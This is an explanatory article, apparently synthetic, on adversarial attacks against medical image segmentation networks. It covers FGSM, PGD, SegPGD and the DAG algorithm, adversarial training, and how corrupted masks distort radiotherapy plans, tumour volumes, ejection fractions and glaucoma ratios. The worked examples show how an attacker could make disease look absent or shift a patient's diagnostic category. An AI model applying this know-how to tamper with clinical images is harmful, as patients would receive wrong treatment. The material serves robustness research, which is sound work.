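# Adversarial examples against medical image segmentation

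## Segmentation networks and adversarial perturbations

Medical image segmentation assigns a class label, such as liver, tumour or background, to every pixel of a medical image. In a three-dimensional scan, the labels are assigned to voxels, which each represent a small box of tissue. The resulting map of labels is called a mask, and neural networks now produce masks that are often close to an expert's. Segmentation networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model's output wrong.

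Small changes to a scan can greatly alter a segmentation network's output. In *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to outline the pancreas in abdominal CT scans, where the organ fills only a small part of the volume and varies a lot in shape. In one illustrated example, the network's mask matched the expert's with a Dice score of 89.30% (Dice measures the overlap of two masks, and 100% is a perfect match). The team then altered the scan, changing each voxel by at most 3% of the network's input intensity range. The altered scan looks the same as the original, so they magnified the difference five times to make it visible in print. The score fell to 48.45% when they made the change in a single step and to 6.06% when they made it in five smaller steps, which produced a noisy mask with many false patches of pancreas.

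### From an image to a mask

Most of the networks in this literature are U-Nets or close relatives, based on the architecture that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015). The architecture is named for its U shape, with one path down and one path up. The downward, or contracting, path repeats a block of two convolutions followed by max pooling. Each convolution replaces a pixel's values with weighted sums over its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a function called the ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the height and width. At each halving, the network doubles the number of channels, or values stored per position. The contracting path reduces an input tile of 572 × 572 pixels to 28 × 28 positions with 1,024 channels each. Each of these positions draws on a wide area of the image, which provides context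 but loses the exact location of edges.

The expanding path restores the resolution. Each step enlarges the map, halves the channels and sets beside the result a copy of the matching map from the contracting path. These copies are the skip connections, and they bring back the fine detail that pooling discarded. Two more convolutions merge the two sources. After the last step each position holds 64 numbers, which a final 1 × 1 convolution turns into one score per class. A softmax converts the scores at pixel i into probabilities:

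pₖ(i) = exp(aₖ(i)) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(i))

Here aₖ(i) is the score for class k at pixel i. Scores of 2 for pancreas and 0 for background give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The mask assigns each pixel its most probable class.

A segmentation network produces one such probability vector for each pixel, whereas a classifier produces one for the whole image. For M classes and an image of H × W pixels, the network's output is therefore an array of size M × H × W. With two classes, a 10 × 10 image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, compared with two possible answers for a classifier. A mask can therefore be wrong to different degrees, from a border that is off by one pixel to a missing organ. The labels are also not independent, because neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping parts of the input, and changing one pixel can affect many labels at once.

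Volumetric models do the same with three-dimensional convolutions. A whole scan rarely fits into a graphics card's memory, so the network processes it in overlapping cubes, and software averages the predictions where they overlap. Li and colleagues used cubes 64 voxels wide. Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, used cubes 96 voxels wide, each overlapping the next by half. An attack on a full scan also has to process it in cubes. Li and colleagues computed the direction of change for each cube and averaged it in the overlaps.

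### Scoring a mask

Let A be the set of pixels that the network marks as foreground and B the set that the expert marks. The three simplest scores are:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels / all pixels

Dice and intersection over union (IoU) both run from 0 to 1. For a single image, they always rank two masks the same way, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). Dice is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or 1. When a scan contains several organs, researchers usually score each organ and take the mean.

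Pixel accuracy behaves differently when the foreground is small, as it usually is in medical images. For example, if an expert marks a 2 × 2 pixel lesion on a 10 × 10 pixel image, the other 96 pixels are background.

| Predicted mask | Shared pixels | Pixel accuracy | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shifted one pixel right | 2 | 96% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shifted one pixel right and one down | 1 | 94% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
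| No lesion at all | 0 | 96% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the third row, the two masks share one pixel. The network misses three lesion pixels and adds three false ones, so six labels out of 100 are wrong. Dice is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25 and IoU is 1/7. In the last row, the network misses the lesion completely but still gets 96% of the pixels right, compared with 94% in the third row, because it labels every background pixel correctly.

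The same gap appears on real images. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, attacked a network that outlines the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With a first version of their attack, the network's output matched their target mask at 94% of pixels, yet the IoU between the two was 47%. They compared the output with this target instead of an expert's mask, but the two metrics are calculated the same way in either case. Pixel accuracy alone is therefore a very poor measure of how well a network has segmented an organ.

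Overlap scores such as Dice do not measure distance, so a false patch beside the liver lowers Dice as much as an equally large one in the opposite corner of the scan. HD95, the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, does measure it. To compute HD95, one finds the distance from each point on each outline to the nearest point on the other, then takes the value below which 95% of these distances fall. Leaving out the top 5% keeps a single stray voxel from determining the score. Lower is better, and HD95 is undefined for an empty mask, which has no outline. Some software pools the distances from both directions and some takes the larger of two separate percentiles, so small differences in HD95 between papers may not be meaningful.

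### From a gradient to an adversarial example

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. For a model f, an image x and its correct output y, an adversarial example is

x̂ = x + δ, with f(x̂) ≠ y and d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where δ is the perturbation, d a measure of distance and ε the perturbation budget. The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change at any single pixel. Under it every pixel may change, each by at most ε. Some authors also report the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, which reflects how much change there is in total.

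The condition f(x̂) ≠ y is a clear test for an attack on a classifier, but almost every segmentation output meets it, because hardly any network reproduces an expert's mask exactly, even on an unaltered scan. Researchers therefore measure damage by how far the segmentation score falls. Malik and colleagues, for instance, report the average drop in Dice score between the clean scan and the attacked one.

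The standard way to find δ turns training around. Training computes a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output gets worse, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower it. An attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from this idea. For a small δ the loss is approximately linear:

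L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ, the gradient at pixel i, is the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and each term of the sum depends on one pixel only. The best choice is therefore the full budget at every pixel, upward where gᵢ is positive and downward where it is negative:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The loss rises by approximately ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. The attack requires only one backward pass through the network, as does a training step.

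An attack step on a four-pixel image is simple enough to compute by hand. In this example, a classifier computes a score s = w·x with weights w = (4, −3, 2, −5) and converts it into a probability of "tumour" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the image x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3), the score is 2.0 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the classifier correctly answers "tumour". The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient has the signs (−, +, −, +), the reverse of the weights' signs. The attack moves each pixel by ε = 0.05 in the direction of its gradient sign, which gives x̂ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.35). The new score is 1.8 − 1.35 + 1.1 − 1.75 = −0.2, and the probability drops to 0.45, which changes the answer to "no tumour".

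For such a linear model, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

The four-pixel example needs a fairly large ε because it has so few pixels. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even if the change to each pixel stays the same. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels (65,536 in total) with weights of size 0.001, an ε of 0.031 moves the score by about 2, which is enough to lower a probability from 0.73 to 0.26. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.008, which is 256 times less.

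Adversarial perturbations can reduce segmentation accuracy much more than noise does. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, compared the two on brain MRI, using noisy and adversarial images that were equally similar to the originals on a standard structural similarity index. A U-Net's Dice score was 0.862 on clean scans and 0.759 on scans with the kind of noise that MRI produces, but averaged 0.453 under attack. In the newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues, Gaussian noise lowered a U-Net's Dice score on abdominal CT by 0.32 points out of 100, while an iterative attack lowered it by 43.66 points.

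That iterative attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. PGD therefore takes several small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

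where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, three downward steps would take it to 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, and the projection sets the last value back to 0.45. FGSM is the case with a single step of size ε. On the four-pixel classifier PGD gains nothing, because the signs never change and both methods end at the same point. On the pancreas scan the five-step version did far more damage than the single step at the same budget, which is direct evidence that the network was not linear over that range.

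PGD can stop at a point where no small step improves the attack, even though a more damaging perturbation exists elsewhere, so attackers often restart it from random points within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several small photographs and handwritten digits, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers. The PGD formula is the same for segmentation, but the loss adds up contributions from all pixels.

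### What a budget of 8/255 allows

An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring grey levels are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attack change each pixel by up to eight grey levels. Malik and colleagues used this value for their main results. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, chose 0.009 for abdominal MRI, a little over two grey levels, to balance stealth and effect.

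CT has no natural scale from 0 to 255. Its voxels hold Hounsfield units, a measure of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and air at about −1000. Before segmentation, software commonly cuts the values off at a lower and an upper limit, the window, and then rescales what remains:

z = (v − low) / (high − low)

The physical size of the change that ε permits depends on that window, so two CT papers with the same ε may be testing attacks of quite different strength. Li and colleagues cut their scans to the range from −100 to 240, a width of 340. (They don't name the unit, but the numbers fit the Hounsfield scale.) On that window, 8/255 comes to 10.7 units, close to their own perturbation budget of 10.2 units. If the window ran from −1000 to 1000, the same 8/255 would permit changes of almost 63 units, more than the difference between many soft tissues. In their training details,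 Malik and colleagues mention rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 but no window, so their 8/255 has no definite equivalent in Hounsfield units.

Clipping also makes the network's input differ from the stored scan, so a perturbation budget set on the clipped scan does not necessarily hold for the stored one. Dense bone at 700 units enters the network of Li and colleagues as 240. An attack computed after clipping may lower that voxel from 240 to about 229. Producing the same input by editing the stored scan would require lowering the voxel from 700 to about 229, a change of about 471 units. Any edit that leaves the bone above 240 has no effect on the network.

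### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD as described are white-box attacks because they use the model's parameters to compute gradients. Black-box attacks do not need the parameters and come in two kinds. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits many slightly different images and works out from the outputs which changes harm the segmentation. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on their own model, the surrogate, and uses them against the model they cannot inspect. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, models with different architectures and training data often fail on the same adversarial example. For the brain MRI figures above, Paschali and colleagues computed their adversarial examples on independently trained networks, and the U-Net still lost almost half its Dice score.

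Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong, so raising the loss is enough. A targeted attack has to produce a particular output y*, so it lowers the loss L(θ, x + δ, y*) by stepping against the gradient instead of along it. For a classifier, y* is usually a single class, but for a segmentation network it is a whole mask, and every pixel has to come out as chosen. Ozbulak and colleagues took their target masks from other patients' images in the same dataset so that the false outline would have a believable shape. The attacker's aim is independent of how much the attacker knows about the network. The attack on the pancreas scan was white-box and untargeted, but a targeted transfer attack is also possible, though harder.

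### Training against the attack

The best-known defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all δ with no entry larger than ε. The attacker chooses δ to solve the inner maximization, while the defender minimizes the result over the model's parameters. In practice, for each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current model and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Li and colleagues trained the pancreas network this way, with the same budget and number of steps as in their attack.

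If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small everywhere, no permitted perturbation could fool the model. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a model trained this way has been tested against strong attacks but not proven robust. The formula also doesn't cover perturbations outside S. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy the method restores under attack and how much it loses on clean scans.

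### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to linearity. Networks built from parts like the ReLU behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up, as in the 65,536-pixel example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and if the explanation were right, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie on the same linear piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This weakens the explanation's premise, although a network can evidently be linear enough for one gradient step to do serious damage. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes instead that the boundary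 between classes may be slightly tilted relative to the region where real images lie, and so pass very close to them. The survey by Dong and colleagues describes two more explanations. Ilyas and colleagues argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can overwrite, and that training rewards a network for relying on them. A causal analysis traces the problem to correlations between an image's style and its label. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they were developed mainly for classifiers.

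## Clinical tasks that depend on an outline

A wrong mask harms a patient only if some part of their care depends on it. Ozbulak and colleagues justify studying segmentation attacks by claiming that a large portion of medical imaging problems are "effectively segmentation problems". They argue that medicine needs precise borders, whereas borders rarely matter in everyday photographs, so researchers settle for detecting or roughly locating objects. Their only source for the size of that portion is a 2009 review by Heimann and Meinzer of statistical shape models, which fit a typical organ shape to a scan. That review covers segmentation methods, so it can't be used to estimate how much of medical imaging consists of other tasks. The first illustration in the paper by Ozbulak and colleagues shows an attack on classification rather than segmentation, in which an altered image flips a classifier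 from "cancer" with 0.95 confidence to "healthy" with 0.99.

Some clinical tasks produce the mask as their end result, as when software outlines organs for radiotherapy. In others, software computes a number from the mask, and the doctor may look only at the number. Still others, such as finding nodules in a lung, do not require a mask, but researchers can recast them as labelling pixels. If every task that could be recast this way counts as depending on an outline, the category covers almost all of medical imaging and means very little.

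### Radiotherapy contours and dose

Before radiotherapy, a clinician or a network outlines the tumour and the healthy organs near it on a planning scan. Planners then enlarge the tumour outline to include cancer cells that the scan cannot show and to allow for breathing and imprecise positioning. A planning program searches for beam directions and intensities that give the enlarged target its prescribed dose and keep each healthy organ within its dose limits. The program locates every organ from its outline alone, so the dose limit does not protect any part of an organ that the outline omits.

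An error in the tumour outline carries through to the target. If a tumour has a radius of 10 mm and the total margin is 5 mm, the target should have a radius of 15 mm. If the outline's radius is 1 mm too small, the target's radius is 14 mm. The tumour still lies inside the target, but the margin around it is 4 mm instead of the 5 mm that planners wanted to cover uncertainties.

For healthy organs, dose limits often cap the fraction of the organ that may receive more than a certain dose. Suppose an organ fills 1,000 voxels, 350 of them receive more than that dose, and the limit is 30%. The plan fails because the fraction is 35%. If the network's mask omits 100 voxels from the high-dose part, the program counts 250 of 900 voxels, or 27.8%, and the plan passes. If the mask instead omits 100 voxels from the low-dose part, the program counts 350 of 900, or 38.9%, and the planners may reduce a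 dose that the tumour needs. Both masks have a Dice score of 0.947, so the score does not distinguish between the two errors.

### Tumour volume and response to treatment

Software calculates a tumour's volume by multiplying the number of voxels in the mask by the volume of one voxel. *A new direction to promote the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2019) lists one such product, Arterys Oncology DL, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in January 2018 for volumetric segmentation of lung nodules and liver lesions.

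Volume is very sensitive to the position of the outline. A spherical lesion with a radius of 10 mm has a volume of 4.19 ml. If a network draws the outline 1 mm too far in all round, the radius becomes 9 mm and the volume 3.05 ml. The ratio of the two volumes is

(9/10)³ = 0.729

so the mask loses about 27% of the lesion. The smaller sphere lies entirely inside the true one, which makes the overlap equal to the smaller sphere:

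Dice = 2 × 0.729 / (1 + 0.729) ≈ 0.84

Many researchers would consider a Dice score of 0.84 good for small or irregular structures. An HD95 (95th-percentile Hausdorff distance) of 1 mm is roughly the width of one voxel on many CT scans. The same 1 mm error matters more in a small lesion than in a large one because it is a larger fraction of the radius, and the relative error in volume is about three times the relative error in radius.

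| True radius | Volume error, outline 1 mm too small | Dice | Volume error, outline 1 mm too large | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | −49% | 0.68 | +73% | 0.73 |
| 10 mm | −27% | 0.84 | +33% | 0.86 |
| 20 mm | −14% | 0.92 | +16% | 0.93 |
| 30 mm | −10% | 0.95 | +10% | 0.95 |

At a radius of 10 mm, the outline that is too large has the bigger volume error but the better Dice score.

If the network draws a sphere of the right size but 2.1 mm to one side, the Dice score is also about 0.84, even though the volume is correct. This error would not matter to a doctor who tracks growth, but in radiotherapy it would move the target by 2.1 mm.

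Doctors compare scans over time to judge whether a treatment works. Errors of the same kind on both scans partly cancel out, so an error on only one scan is more dangerous. If the network outlines a 10 mm lesion with a diameter 1 mm too small on the first scan and correctly on the second, an unchanged lesion appears to have grown by 37% in volume. Guidelines for lung nodules commonly treat a 25% increase in volume as real growth.

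Most cancer trials measure tumours by diameter rather than volume. Under RECIST 1.1, the usual criteria for solid tumours, radiologists add up the longest diameters of up to five lesions (lymph nodes follow a slightly different rule). A fall of at least 30% from the first scan is a partial response, and a rise of at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest earlier sum is progression. A radiologist can measure a diameter without a mask by marking two points, but if software derives it from a mask, a small error can change the category. For example, a single lesion that shrinks from 20 mm to 15.5 mm has lost 22.5% of its diameter, which RECIST classes as stable disease. If the outline on the second scan is 1 mm too small all round, the measured diameter is 13.5 mm, a fall of 32.5%, and the patient is wrongly classed as having a partial response.

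### Ejection fraction

The ejection fraction (EF) is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out in one beat:

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

The end-diastolic volume (EDV) is the volume of the ventricle when it is fullest, and the end-systolic volume (ESV) is its volume after it contracts. On an MRI scan, a network outlines the cavity on each slice. Software multiplies each outlined area by the distance between slices and adds up the results, once for each of the two moments. Someone also has to pick these two moments from the moving images. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that Kong and colleagues built for this step alone.

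A patient with an end-diastolic volume (EDV) of 120 ml and an end-systolic volume (ESV) of 60 ml has an ejection fraction of 60/120, or 50%. If the software measures the ESV as 51 ml, the ejection fraction becomes 69/120, or 57.5%. The mask is missing 15% of the ESV, but in a spherical cavity of that size, the outline would be only 1.3 mm too far in, and the Dice score would be 0.92.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Heart-failure guidelines divide patients at ejection fractions of about 40% and 50%. The patient in the example is just inside the group with preserved function, and a reading of 57.5% leaves them there. If the software reads the ESV as 69 ml, the ejection fraction is 42.5% and the patient moves to the group with mildly reduced function, for which treatment can differ. Equal relative errors at both moments cancel out, so if both volumes come out 15% too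 small, at 102 and 51 ml, the ejection fraction is still 50%. An attacker who wanted to change the ejection fraction would therefore have to shift the two outlines by different proportions.

Developers can train a network to predict the ejection fraction directly from an ultrasound video, without producing a mask. With a mask, though, a doctor can check whether the outline follows the wall of the heart.

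### The cup-to-disc ratio

The network attacked by Ozbulak and colleagues outlines the optic disc, which has a pale hollow in its centre called the cup. In glaucoma, nerve fibres die and the cup grows. Eye doctors usually divide the height of the cup by the height of the disc. Many regard a ratio above 0.6 or 0.7, or a difference of 0.2 between the two eyes, as suspicious.

In an optic disc 1.8 mm high, a cup 0.9 mm high gives a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.50. If a network draws the cup 0.1 mm too far out at both the top and the bottom, the cup's height becomes 1.1 mm and the ratio rises to 0.61. Drawing the disc too large lowers the ratio. A cup 1.3 mm high in the same disc gives 0.72, but if the network draws the disc 2.1 mm high, the ratio falls to 0.62. An attack on the disc outline alone could therefore make a diseased eye look healthier.

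The vertical cup-to-disc ratio depends only on the top and bottom of each outline. If the predicted cup is far too wide but has the correct height, the Dice score drops and the ratio stays the same. A few false cup pixels near the upper rim of the disc hardly affect Dice but can raise the ratio sharply, unless the software discards stray patches first.

Glaucoma software does not have to compute the cup-to-disc ratio. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, a systematic review, covers 46 studies on glaucoma, which mainly report detection, referral and the prediction of later damage. A classifier can produce all of these from the whole image.

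### Tasks that need no mask

Triage software for chest X-rays moves urgent images, such as one with a suspected collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. It has to give one answer per image. Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* describes how Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and his team classify FDA-authorized devices. In their classification, triage devices output a binary prediction for an exam, which notifies a clinician to review it sooner. Diagnosis devices output a score or category and do not mark a suspicious region.

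Triage is an established use of AI. One type began in 2018, when the FDA authorized software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The agency has since cleared 85 further submissions under the same product code.

Screening is also far from segmentation. A screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, decides whether to refer a person to an eye doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* includes 82 studies on this disease and the related swelling of the central retina, and their outcomes are mostly screening, grading, detection and referral. Report generation is even further from segmentation because the network turns an image into text, and its errors are false or missing statements.

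Even a measurement doesn't always require an outline. Pathology software, for example, counts dividing cells or estimates how much of a tissue sample is tumour. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, developers of such tools may use detection, segmentation, classification or regression, depending on the task. In regression, the network outputs the number directly.

A product can depend on segmentation even when its final output is not an outline. Litjens and colleagues note that segmentation is often an important first step in computer-aided detection. A program that looks for lung nodules may first outline the lungs and ignore everything outside them. If an attack shrinks that outline and excludes a nodule near the chest wall, the later steps never process the nodule. The program then reports a clear scan, and the user may not see the outline.

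### Detection recast as segmentation

Finding nodules is the usual example of a detection task that researchers treat as segmentation. They train a U-Net to label each voxel as nodule or background, then join neighbouring nodule voxels into patches and treat each patch as one finding. Litjens and colleagues found in their survey that most deep learning systems for object detection worked roughly this way, classifying pixels and then extracting candidate objects. *Retina U-Net* (2018) calls semantic segmentation the de facto standard for detecting anatomical structures in a clinical context.

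The same paper argues that the clinically relevant result concerns whole objects. A radiologist wants to know whether a nodule is there and where, and deriving that from labelled pixels takes improvised rules or an additional model. Retina U-Net is an object detector that also learns from the masks in its training data. It outperformed both a U-Net with such rules and common detectors that did not use the full masks. Masks are therefore valuable for training a detector even when the task doesn't require them as output.

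*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, treats classification of whole images, detection of objects, semantic segmentation and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, as separate problems. According to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), it is a common mistake to evaluate detection with segmentation scores such as Dice. If a patient has two spherical nodules, 20 mm and 5 mm across, and the network outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one, it has found half of the nodules. Dice is still 0.99, because the small nodule makes up only 1.5% of the total volume.

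An attack that deletes the small nodule would be serious for a detection program but would barely lower Dice. An attack that makes the large nodule's outline ragged would lower Dice far more, but the program would still find the nodule. Treating nodule detection as "effectively" segmentation therefore hides missed nodules, the error that matters most to the patient.

### How common segmentation is

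Segmentation was the dominant task in research at the last careful count. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) analysed 150 biomedical image analysis challenges, public competitions in which teams run their algorithms on the same images. The challenges took place up to the end of 2016 and contained 549 tasks, of which 70% were segmentation and 10% were classification.

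These shares reflect what organizers can turn into a competition as well as what hospitals need. The median task had only 15 training cases. That can be enough for segmentation, because each scan supplies millions of labelled voxels, but a classifier would get only 15 labels. The most common imaging techniques in the challenges were MRI, CT and microscopy. Hospitals take plain X-rays far more often than CT or MRI scans, and many X-ray tasks, including triage, need no outline. Segmentation's share would probably be smaller if it were counted by examinations performed.

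Organizers also paid little attention to the clinical measurements calculated from the masks. They used Dice in 92% of the 383 segmentation tasks, and in 77% of all tasks they didn't justify their choice of metric. Such a competition can miss clinically important differences, as in the radiotherapy example, where two masks with the same Dice score led to opposite decisions. *Metrics reloaded* recommends choosing the metric based on what matters in the medical domain.

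Segmentation is also the most common subject in the literature survey by Litjens and colleagues, which covers more than 300 papers up to February 2017. The survey counts 47 papers from 2015 onwards on the classification of whole exams. However, the number of papers is a poor guide to their influence. The two studies that Litjens and colleagues single out for accuracy close to that of human experts, by Gulshan and colleagues on retinal photographs and by Esteva and colleagues on skin lesions, both classified images. Both surveys are almost ten years old and predate the recent growth of report generation.

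Authorized products are closer to clinical practice. Carey reports that Lotter's team grouped 1,016 FDA authorizations up to December 2024 into 736 devices. The AI analyses data in 85.6% of them and produces or improves data in the rest, for example by enhancing an image. Of the analysis devices, 65% perform what the team calls quantification or feature localization, which works out at about 410 devices, or 56% of the total. Triage is performed by 12.9% of the analysis devices, or about 81 devices, which is 11% of the total.

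The team combined quantification and localization because devices often do both, for instance by segmenting a structure and then computing its volume, as in the cardiac example. But the category can also include devices that place two measuring points or mark a location without outlining anything, so 56% is too high as an estimate of devices that draw and measure a mask. Devices in the detection and triage categories may also use masks internally. On this evidence, "a large portion" is a fair description of the market, but the data don't support "most".

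Alshahrani's newer analysis of the FDA list covers all 1,614 entries up to June 2026, of which 1,230 belong to radiology. The most frequent product code, with 305 entries, is automated radiological image processing software, a category too broad to show which products produce segmentation masks. Another 399 entries are scanners and other imaging systems, in which AI typically helps to reconstruct the image, reduce noise, position the patient or take measurements. Alshahrani also stresses that the list records authorizations, not use, so a widely used device counts the same as an unused one.

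The choice of categories can change a device type's share by a factor of ten. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the FDA list in January 2026 by main function. Measurement, quantification and modelling made up 5.7%, compared with 56% for the nearest category in Lotter's classification. Interpretation of images and signals made up 57.5%, decision support including triage 28.0%, and treatment planning 7.7%. Two coders worked independently and agreed on 96.3% of the American and Australian entries, so careless sorting can't explain the gap. Counting every authorization instead of every device may explain part of it, but most of it probably comes from the definitions. Rowe and colleagues restrict the measurement category to devices without a primary diagnostic or predictive claim. They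 place software that outlines organs for radiotherapy under interpretation, together with fracture detectors, unless it also generates a treatment plan.

Chinese regulators likewise sort software by its purpose. Of the 43 devices reviewed in one part of *Data-Driven Analysis of AI in Medical Device Software in China* (2024), 30 are decision support software and 5 are image or data processing software. The paper suggests that the regulator may assign a lower risk class to algorithms that mainly improve image quality or perform segmentation. A decision support product can contain the same segmentation network, in which case the outline is a direct input to the advice a doctor receives.

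## Attacks that make as many pixels as possible wrong

FGSM and PGD carry over to segmentation if the attacker adds up one loss per pixel. For an image with N pixels, the attack raises

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ, with Lᵢ = −ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class at pixel i. Lᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is also a common training loss. The factor 1/N makes no difference, because FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient.

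### One perturbation for thousands of labels

A single perturbation has to change thousands of labels at once, and each input pixel affects many of them. The attack moves input pixel j in the direction of the sign of

gⱼ = Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂xⱼ

Suppose brightening pixel j raises the loss of one label at a rate of 3 and lowers the loss of another at a rate of 2. The sum is +1, so the attack brightens the pixel, and the second label becomes harder to make wrong.

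Neighbouring labels also share most of their input. After two 3 × 3 convolutions, each output depends on a 5 × 5 square of the image, and the squares of two adjacent outputs have 20 of their 25 pixels in common. In a full U-Net the overlap is almost complete. This helps the attacker inside an organ, because a change that turns one label from liver to background tends to do the same to the labels around it. It hinders the attacker at the organ's edge, where the attack has to push one label towards background and the next towards liver by changing nearly the same input pixels.

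### Pixels that are already wrong

Raising a classifier's loss is a good way to attack it because a higher loss makes a wrong answer more likely. In segmentation, however, the loss is summed over pixels, and the sum can rise without any more labels changing. If the true-class probability of an already misclassified pixel falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss rises by 4.6 and the mask stays the same. The loss rises by only 0.8 when a correct pixel in a two-class task falls from 0.9 to 0.4, even though its label flips.

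The gradient has the same bias. For a pixel with true-class probability p, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit (its score before the softmax) is p − 1. Its size is therefore 0.99 at p = 0.01 and 0.1 at p = 0.9. Take an image of 1,000 pixels, of which an attack has already fooled 900, and let those have p = 0.01 while the other 100 are still correct at p = 0.9:

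900 × 0.99 = 891

100 × 0.1 = 10

The fooled pixels supply 99% of the total, although changing them further doesn't help the attack. The effect on the image also depends on how strongly each logit responds to each input pixel, so the 99% is only an illustration.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proved the general version. With K classes, the squared length of a pixel's logit gradient lies between K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p). Both limits grow as p falls, so the pixels that are already most wrong have the most influence on the next step. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, plotted the loss during PGD attacks and found that wrong pixels made up most of it. PGD eventually succeeds, but it needs many steps, so a researcher who stops early will overestimate the network's robustness.

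### Dense Adversary Generation

The simplest remedy is to leave the fooled pixels out. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this in Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), five years before SegPGD. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random permutation π of the classes in which no class keeps its place. Each pixel with correct class yᵢ gets the wrong class π(yᵢ) as its goal.
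2. Find the active set T, the pixels that the network still labels correctly.
3. Add up the gradients over these pixels only: r = Σ over i ∈ T of ∇ₓ[ f(i, π(yᵢ)) − f(i, yᵢ) ], where f(i, c) is the logit of class c at pixel i.
4. Scale r so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 intensity scale, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until T is empty or 200 steps have passed.

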